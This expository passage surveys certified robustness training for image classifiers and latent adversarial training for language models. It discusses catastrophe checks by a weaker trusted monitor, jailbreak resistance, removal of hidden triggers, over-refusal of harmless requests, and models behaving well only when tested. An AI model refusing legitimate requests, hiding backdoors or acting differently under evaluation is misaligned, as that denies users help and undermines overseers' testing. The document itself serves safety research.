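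The catastrophe check can also make a model decline too often. The Alignment Research Center describes a possible check in which a weaker, trusted model examines a stronger model's proposals and flags whatever it doesn't understand. The stronger model could then use its extra ability only in ways that the weaker model could follow. The centre assumes that some useful model would almost never trigger the check, but says it doesn't yet know how to build a check that makes this possible and still has a reasonable chance of catching every catastrophe.

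### When inaction is catastrophic

The Alignment Research Center notes that blocking a model's outputs in a high-stakes situation might itself be catastrophic if there is no safe fallback.

Suppose the controller has no water gauge, and the dam will burst during a flood unless it obeys the operator's order to open the gates. Keeping the gates closed is catastrophic if the order is genuine, and opening them is catastrophic if it comes from an impostor. If the set of pseudo-inputs contains both cases, no controller passes, so there is no best safe model and the loss of capability is undefined. This violates Christiano's condition that the model must easily be able to avoid catastrophe on every pseudo-input.

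An attacker could also exploit a model's tendency to abstain. If a flood controller abstains on unfamiliar inputs, an attacker can cause a disaster by sending it such inputs while the water is rising, even if the answers it does give are rarely wrong.

Sometimes engineers can make inaction safe again by changing the surroundings instead of the model. For example, a dam can have a spillway that carries away water above a certain level without a command. If the spillway can handle the largest possible flood, the controller can safely keep the gates closed. Doing so still gives up the benefit of controlled releases, so the loss of capability is again defined but may be large.

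*Relaxed adversarial training for inner alignment* limits the claim in a similar way. Hubinger hoped that developers could remain competitive while using advanced machine learning only where there are clear notions of acceptability. If this restriction keeps them from using a model in a profitable field, the lost opportunity is also a cost, but comparing models on a fixed task doesn't measure it.

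### Shrinking the set without losing real inputs

Removing impossible cases from the penalty either reduces the capability lost or leaves it unchanged. To preserve soundness, developers must be sure that every case they remove is impossible.

One safe method is to split the real inputs into cases, as branch-and-bound does, and compute an outer bound for each. With two cases, if S1 contains every state the first can produce and S2 contains every state the second can produce, their union contains every reachable state. The union can also leave out many unreachable states that a single bound would include.

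For the |x| network with adjustable weights, splitting the inputs at x = 0 gives an interval limit of w1 for one half and w2 for the other. The network then passes if each weight is at most 1.5, whereas without the split their sum had to be at most 1.5. Both weights can therefore be 1, which reduces the capability lost to the penalty from 0.25 to 0.

The cases must cover every real input. If one case covered inputs up to 0 and the other began at 0.01, the check would miss any failure between 0 and 0.01.

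Another safe method is to remove states after proving that no input can reach them. For the |x| network, adding the upper edges of the two triangles proved that h1 + h2 is at most 1, so developers can remove every state with a larger sum, including (1, 1). The unreachable state (½, ½) remains, but it does no harm here because its output is only 1 when the weights are 1.

Training can invalidate such a proof. Suppose an update changes the second neuron from ReLU(−x) to ReLU(0.5 − x). The input −1 now produces h1 = 0 and h2 = 1.5, a real state whose sum is above 1. If the developers still excluded every state with a sum above 1, the check would be unsound. They need to recompute the bound for the new weights, as certified training does at every step.

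For the dam, developers can split "an authenticated order" into orders from the operator and orders from anyone else, and remove the second case if they can prove that nobody else can produce a valid signature. The proof will assume that the operator's key stays secret and that nobody breaks the signature scheme. With an RSA signature, for example, anyone who factored the large number in the public key could forge orders. If the developers remove the case anyway, their guarantee should state that it holds only under these assumptions.

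### Removing cases that only look implausible

The fact that nobody has ever seen a case is not enough reason to remove it. Suppose the dam has received 10,000 authenticated orders, all from the operator. Under the uniform prior used earlier for clean tests, there is still about an even chance that at least one of the next 10,000 will come from an impostor. That prior may be too pessimistic for a well-designed signature scheme, but then the reason for a lower estimate is knowledge of the scheme, not the clean record.

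The same problem affects filters that keep only internal states resembling those seen in training. Such a filter might remove many unreachable states and considerably reduce the capability lost. But the switch in the factoring rule is off in all the training data, so a state with the switch on would look highly implausible. The filter would probably remove that state, even though real inputs can produce it once somebody publishes the factors.

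Developers can make the same tradeoff more gradually by weighting pseudo-inputs by probability, so that an unlikely case counts for little instead of nothing. Giving the dam's impostors a small enough weight reduces the capability lost to the penalty, but the developers then accept whatever risk remains.

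## Measured costs in classifiers and language models

The clearest measurements of the downsides of penalising unreachable states come from image classifiers, because researchers have run the same test on them for years. The test uses CIFAR-10, a set of 32 × 32 pixel photographs of ten kinds of object, such as frogs and aeroplanes. Each pixel has three colour values between 0 and 255. At a perturbation size of 2/255, an attacker may change each colour value by up to 2, and at 8/255 by up to 8.

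Researchers report two figures for each network. Standard accuracy, also called natural accuracy, is the percentage of unaltered test photographs that the network classifies correctly. Certified accuracy is the percentage for which a verifier also proves that no permitted change would make the answer wrong.

### Certified accuracy on CIFAR-10

The table shows the progress of ReLU networks since 2020. The figures up to 2024 are the originally published ones, collected in Kaulen, Shavit and Hoos (2026), *Rethinking Evaluation Paradigms in IBP-based Certified Training*. The figures for CC-Dist are averages over six training runs, from De Palma (2026), *Learning Better Certified Models from Empirically-Robust Teachers*. Those for AD-CERT come from Melis, Martínez Del Rincón and Sharma (2026), *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation*.

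| Training method | Standard, 2/255 | Certified, 2/255 | Standard, 8/255 | Certified, 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CROWN-IBP (2020) | 71.52% | 53.97% | 46.29% | 33.38% |
| Improved interval training (2021) | 66.84% | 52.85% | 48.94% | 34.97% |
| SABR (2023) | 79.24% | 62.84% | 52.38% | 35.13% |
| MTL-IBP (2024) | 80.11% | 63.24% | 53.35% | 35.44% |
| CC-Dist (2026) | 81.59% | 64.43% | 55.18% | 35.05% |
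| AD-CERT (2026) | 79.21% | 65.08% | 53.69% | 35.84% |

CROWN-IBP combines interval bounds with tighter linear ones, and the 2021 method uses intervals alone with better starting weights. SABR and MTL-IBP combine intervals with adversarial attacks. The two methods from 2026, CC-Dist and AD-CERT, also train the new network to imitate a teacher network that has undergone ordinary adversarial training. In CC-Dist the new network learns to copy the teacher's internal features, and in AD-CERT it learns to copy the teacher's output scores.

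Since 2020, certified accuracy has risen by about 11 percentage points at 2/255 but by only 2.5 points at 8/255. At 8/255, the AD-CERT network still misclassifies 46% of unaltered photographs.

This may partly reflect fundamental limitations that De Palma suspects ReLU networks have at a perturbation size of 8/255. SortNet, whose architecture restricts how fast its outputs can change as its input changes, reached a standard accuracy of 54.84% and a certified accuracy of 40.39% at that size. De Palma also cites evidence that additional generated training data improves networks of SortNet's kind.

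### The price of a proof

AD-CERT networks have the same architecture as their teachers, so comparing the two shows roughly how much accuracy is lost to obtain the proofs. Melis and colleagues also tested both with AutoAttack, a standard collection of attacks.

| | Teacher, 2/255 | AD-CERT, 2/255 | Teacher, 8/255 | AD-CERT, 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard accuracy | 88.67% | 79.21% | 73.55% | 53.69% |
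| Accuracy under AutoAttack | 72.41% | 68.39% | 41.99% | 36.69% |
| Certified accuracy | About 0% | 65.08% | About 0% | 35.84% |

The AD-CERT networks lost 9 points of standard accuracy at 2/255 and 20 points at 8/255. They also did worse than their teachers under attack, so the training made them easier to verify but not measurably more robust.

However, the teachers may be less robust than they look. The attacks show only that the teacher's worst-case accuracy at 8/255 is at most 41.99%, and the verifier proved almost nothing about it, whereas the AD-CERT network's worst-case accuracy must lie between 35.84% and 36.69%. Some of the apparent loss of accuracy could therefore come from removing failures that no attack had found.

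The figure of about 0% for the teachers comes from a small sample. Melis and colleagues tried to verify only ten photographs for each teacher, with a limit of 1,000 seconds per photograph. De Palma tested similar teachers on 500 photographs and certified 1.2% at 2/255 and none at 8/255.

Comparing with an adversarially trained teacher also leaves out any standard accuracy already lost to adversarial training, so the total loss in standard accuracy relative to ordinary training is probably larger.

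### How much of the cost comes from poor tuning

Some of the measured cost comes from imperfect training, not from the pseudo-input set itself.

*CTBENCH* (2024), a benchmark, retrained the main methods under the same conditions and found that almost all of them did better than their published results. The advantage of recent methods over older ones shrank considerably when both were tuned equally carefully.

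Kaulen and colleagues searched for the best combinations of standard and certified accuracy. They ran 300 trials for each method and perturbation size, varying settings such as the learning rate and the weight on the interval loss. At a perturbation size of 2/255, CROWN-IBP had a standard accuracy of 67.60% and a certified accuracy of 57.11% in the earlier benchmark. Their search raised these to 76.33% and 60.94%. Nearly 9 points of the apparent loss in standard accuracy had therefore come from poor settings rather than from the need to prove the network safe.

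At 8/255, the search mostly confirmed that progress had stalled. Plain interval training reached 52.59% standard and 35.09% certified accuracy, each about one percentage point below AD-CERT. The standard deviation across repeated training runs was up to half a point, so small differences between the leading methods mean little.

Most of these percentages also somewhat overstate how often the networks would pass on new photographs, although the proof for each test photograph remains valid. Researchers commonly choose their settings by looking at results on the test photographs, and Kaulen and colleagues did the same so that others could compare results. When they chose settings on separate photographs instead, the results at 2/255 were worse for every method.

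### The paradox of certified training

A tighter relaxation includes fewer unreachable states, so one would expect training with it to produce better networks. *On the Paradox of Certified Training* (Jovanović, Balunović et al., 2021) tested this with five relaxations on four image datasets, using each relaxation both to train a network and to certify it.

Each of the five relaxations has a tightness score, measured on the same ordinarily trained network. The score is the area under a curve that plots the percentage of images the relaxation could certify against the size of the permitted change. The table compares these scores with certified accuracy after training, for changes of up to 0.3 on MNIST and 8/255 on CIFAR-10.

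| Relaxation | Tightness | Certified, MNIST | Certified, CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intervals | 0.73 | 86.8% | 29.0% |
| hBox | 1.76 | 83.7% | 20.0% |
| CROWN-IBP (R) | 2.15 | 75.4% | 24.3% |
| DeepZ | 3.00 | 69.8% | 22.8% |
| CROWN | 3.36 | 70.2% | Ran out of memory |

DeepZ is equivalent to Wong and Kolter's relaxation. CROWN uses the same upper line for each ReLU but chooses between two lower lines. CROWN-IBP (R) computes the intermediate ranges with intervals and the final bounds with CROWN. hBox uses intervals only for neurons that could be either on or off.

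Intervals gave the best result in both columns despite being the loosest relaxation. One tighter relaxation did slightly better on another dataset, but no tighter relaxation was consistently better.

The comparison with hBox shows that the problem is in training. hBox is provably tighter than intervals, so it would have certified at least the 86.8% of MNIST images that intervals certified on the interval-trained network. Training with hBox produced a network on which only 83.7% were certified, although a better one existed in the same class. This is an example of harder optimisation, one of the three sources of cost in the previous section.

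### Continuity and sensitivity

Jovanović and colleagues attribute the difficulty to two properties of the training loss. The first is continuity, which means a tiny change in the weights cannot make the bound jump.

CROWN lacks this property. For example, a network that outputs ReLU(x + w) + 1, where x lies between −1 and 1 and w is an adjustable weight, has a lowest output of 1 for every w between −1 and 1. When w is 0 or less, CROWN replaces the ReLU's output with 0 in its lower bound, which correctly gives 1. When w is above 0, CROWN replaces it with x + w, which gives a lower bound of only w.

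The bound therefore falls from 1 to almost 0 as w passes 0. Suppose the goal of training is to raise the lower bound, and w is 0.01. The gradient is positive there because increasing w would raise the bound slowly. It does not reflect the jump to 1 that would come from reducing w by 0.01. In a large network, such jumps can occur at many neurons.

The second property is low sensitivity, which means that the bound changes in a simple way as the weights change. Jovanović and colleagues measured sensitivity by moving the first layer's weights a distance δ in a fixed direction and writing the output bounds as a function of δ. With intervals, the bounds consist of straight pieces. With DeepZ and CROWN, every uncertain ReLU introduces the factor u/(u − l), where both l and u depend on δ, and later layers combine and multiply these fractions. The result is a ratio of polynomials whose degree can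 reach

2 × 3^B × M^(B+1),

where M is the number of neurons in each layer and B is one less than the number of hidden layers. For three hidden layers of 100 neurons, this is 18 million, compared with 1 for intervals. The formula gives only an upper limit, but functions of this kind can have many local optima in which gradient descent gets stuck.

Of the five relaxations, only intervals are both continuous and low in sensitivity. hBox has low sensitivity but is discontinuous, DeepZ is continuous but highly sensitive, and both versions of CROWN are discontinuous and highly sensitive.

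Comparing five relaxations cannot isolate the effect of discontinuity, because they differ in many other ways. A more controlled experiment altered interval propagation by widening the bounds before each ReLU, and used a parameter to vary how often the amount of widening jumped. At one level of looseness, the version with the fewest jumps certified 81.8% of MNIST images, while the version with the most certified 57.0%. When the bounds were only slightly wider than ordinary intervals, the number of jumps made almost no difference. Discontinuity can therefore greatly reduce the share of images certified, but the effect depends on the size of the jumps.

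The team also tried to fix the tighter relaxations directly, but improving one property often worsened another, and none of the modified versions outperformed intervals.

### Smoothing the loss

Balauca, Müller and colleagues (2024), in *Gaussian Loss Smoothing Enables Certified Training with Tight Convex Relaxations*, left the relaxation unchanged and smoothed the loss instead. They replaced the loss at the current weights with its average over many nearby weights drawn from a Gaussian distribution. In the one-neuron example, this turns the jump at w = 0 into a slope that training can use from nearby. A distribution that is too narrow leaves the bad local optima in place, and one that is too wide removes the good ones as well.

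Computing the average exactly is infeasible, so the team used two approximations. One evaluates the loss at random pairs of points on opposite sides of the current weights and moves towards the better side. It needs no gradients but is slow. The other averages the gradients at a few nearby points, as few as two in the experiments, and is up to 40 times as fast.

The team first trained a small network on CIFAR-10 with a perturbation radius of 2/255 and verified every result with the same complete verifier. CROWN's tighter bounds helped once the training method could make use of them. With ordinary gradients, training with CROWN gave a certified accuracy of 36.72%, compared with 37.69% for intervals. With the slower smoothing method, CROWN's certified accuracy rose to 38.95%. Its standard accuracy was then 54.17%, compared with 48.05% for interval training with ordinary gradients.

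The faster method worked on a network with 1.25 million parameters. CROWN with smoothing reached 72.64% standard and 59.34% certified accuracy, while a carefully tuned version of MTL-IBP reached 70.60% and 56.36%. The leading results in the first table are higher, but they come from much larger networks, on which CROWN still requires too much computation to train with.

The gains did not extend to large perturbations. At 8/255, the small network reached a certified accuracy of 25.72% with ordinary interval training and 22.19% with smoothed CROWN, slightly lower than with unsmoothed CROWN. Smoothing therefore explains part of the paradox, but it has not removed the large loss of accuracy at 8/255.

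### Small boxes and blended losses

The leading methods reduce the cost in another way, by applying the training penalty over a set that is not an outer bound and leaving the proof until after training.

SABR, which Müller and colleagues introduced in 2023, first uses an attack to look for a harmful change to a training image. It then places a small box around the altered image, inside the full set of permitted changes, and computes interval bounds for that box alone. If the box is a tenth as wide as the full set in each of the 3,072 colour values, it contains one part in 10^3,072 of the permitted images.

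For the |x| network, intervals over the whole input range give an upper limit of 2 instead of 1 because they allow an impossible state in which both neurons are on. If the attack finds x = 0.9, a box from 0.8 to 1 gives a limit of 1, so training doesn't penalize the network for that state. But the box would also miss a network's failure at x = −0.5.

MTL-IBP instead blends two losses:

(1 − α) × loss under attack + α × loss from interval bounds.

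The blended loss may be higher or lower than the true worst-case loss. Suppose the attack finds a loss of 0.2, the true worst-case loss is 1, and the interval bound is 5. With α = 0.05, the blended loss is 0.44, less than half the true worst-case loss.

AD-CERT replaces the loss under attack with a term that rewards imitating the teacher. When Melis and colleagues reduced the weight on its interval loss, standard accuracy rose, while certified accuracy rose at first and then fell sharply. Although a low interval loss doesn't prove anything by itself, training needs some weight on this loss to produce networks that a verifier can handle.

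A separate verifier provides the proof, which covers every permitted change to each test photograph. Melis and colleagues gave α,β-CROWN up to 1,000 seconds per photograph and counted only photographs for which it completed a proof. If a small box misses a failure, the photograph doesn't count towards certified accuracy.

These methods do not need a sound training penalty because a sound check follows training. But the trained network must also be simple enough to pass that check, and the adversarially trained teachers were not.

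### Language models trained against internal edits

Nobody has demonstrated a comparable final check for catastrophic behaviour in a language model. The large CIFAR-10 networks have about 17 million parameters, and a language model with 7 billion has about 400 times as many. Verification is slow even for these much smaller networks. Kaulen and colleagues spent 1,311 hours verifying the selected MTL-IBP networks at 2/255, although they later found that a shorter time limit would have reduced this to 208 hours without changing the comparison.

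Language models are hard to verify because of their size, and because their developers lack the exact definitions of failure and permitted inputs that a verifier needs. Developers therefore evaluate latent adversarial training by attacking the finished model, which gives a lower bound on its failures.

Casper and colleagues tested the bounded edits described earlier on an image classifier, a text classifier and a chat model (Llama 2 with 7 billion parameters). Training on these edits usually gave better robustness to unfamiliar attacks and better performance on ordinary data than adversarial training on the inputs. Edited activations can therefore be a better training signal than edited inputs, even though many of the edited states may be impossible. The comparison doesn't show how much accuracy an ideal model would lose.

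Their adversary looked for any edit that made the desired output less likely. In *Latent Adversarial Training Improves Robustness to Persistent Harmful Behaviors in LLMs* (2024), Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues instead gave the adversary the specific goal of finding a small edit that makes the model comply with a harmful request. They then trained the model to refuse despite the edit. They edited several layers at once in chat models from the Llama 2 and Llama 3 families.

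This targeted version made the models more resistant to jailbreaks, which are prompts meant to get around a model's refusals. It outperformed R2D2, an earlier defence that searches for harmful prompts during training, and needed far less computation. It also helped to remove hidden triggers that the developers didn't know, and to remove unwanted knowledge so that the model had more difficulty relearning it. Performance on general benchmarks changed only slightly.

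### Refusing harmless requests

A model can resist every jailbreak by refusing every request, so researchers also need to measure how often it refuses harmless ones. General benchmarks may not reveal this, because a model can answer multiple-choice questions as well as it did before this training and still refuse an innocent request in conversation.

Xhonneux, Sordoni and colleagues looked for this problem in *Efficient Adversarial Training in LLMs with Continuous Attacks* (2024). Their adversary changes the prompt's embeddings instead of searching for new words, so each attack takes much less compute. Alongside the usual benchmarks, they tested models on harmless requests phrased like harmful ones. They warned that adversarially trained models can score well on the benchmarks while refusing such requests.

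The geometry of the edits suggests one way this can happen. Suppose a model represents a request to kill a person at 0 on an internal scale, and a request to kill a frozen computer program at 3. Training the model to refuse everywhere within a distance of 4 from the harmful request also trains it to refuse at 3. If the model has no other information by that layer, it must refuse both requests. The dam example has the same problem of shared observation, but here the harmless request is a real input.

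Adding harmless requests to the training data would expose the conflict but not resolve it, because the model would then be trained both to refuse and to comply at 3. Developers could reduce the radius below 3, edit an earlier layer where the requests are further apart, or train the model to separate them more clearly. Reducing the radius gives up protection against states that real attacks might produce. Measuring refusals over a range of radii would show this tradeoff better than a single benchmark score.

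### What the attacks cannot measure

None of these language-model studies measures coverage, meaning how many of the states that real inputs produce lie within the permitted edits. Developers could measure it by recording a model's activations on prompts not used in training, including newly discovered jailbreaks, and calculating how far each state lies from the nearest state used in training. If the permitted radius is 6 and a tenth of the new states lie farther away than that, the training set does not cover that tenth.

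A good result would still apply only to the prompts in the sample, and would not show whether the adversary had found the worst state within each ball. A low attack success rate therefore combines the effects of coverage, the adversary's strength and the choice of test prompts.

### The safety-factor argument

Casper defends testing models under unrealistic conditions by comparing it with engineering. Engineers design buildings to hold more weight than they expect, such as 30 tonnes for a floor that will normally carry 10, because their estimates of the load and the materials may be wrong. On this view, a model that behaves well even when an adversary edits its activations has a margin of safety against ordinary attacks, which can change only the prompt.

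The argument is a good reason not to dismiss a failure just because no known prompt produces it. An edited state may reveal a dangerous rule that a future prompt could trigger, for example by containing the factors of RSA-2048.

But the comparison with buildings holds only if passing a severe test implies passing milder ones, which may not be true of activations. A floor that can hold 30 tonnes can usually hold 10 tonnes placed in the same way. A model that withstands large edits around familiar prompts may still fail on an unfamiliar prompt whose activations lie outside the tested region. In the earlier disc example, the model passed every edit within a radius of 0.4 but failed at a real state elsewhere. Even within the tested region, an adversary may miss the worst edit, whereas an engineer who loads a floor knows how much weight is on it.

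Unlike a floor, a language model may also respond differently because it is being tested, by learning to behave well only when its activations are edited. Adding margin to a floor usually takes more material, but the floor still works, whereas training a model with a larger radius may make it refuse requests it should answer.

An engineer can state a safety factor because the expected load and the tested load are both measured in tonnes. For a language model, the permitted radius measures the size of an edit, but nobody has established what radius corresponds to the strongest attack a user could make. A radius of 6 might be three times the radius needed in one direction and half of what is needed in another.
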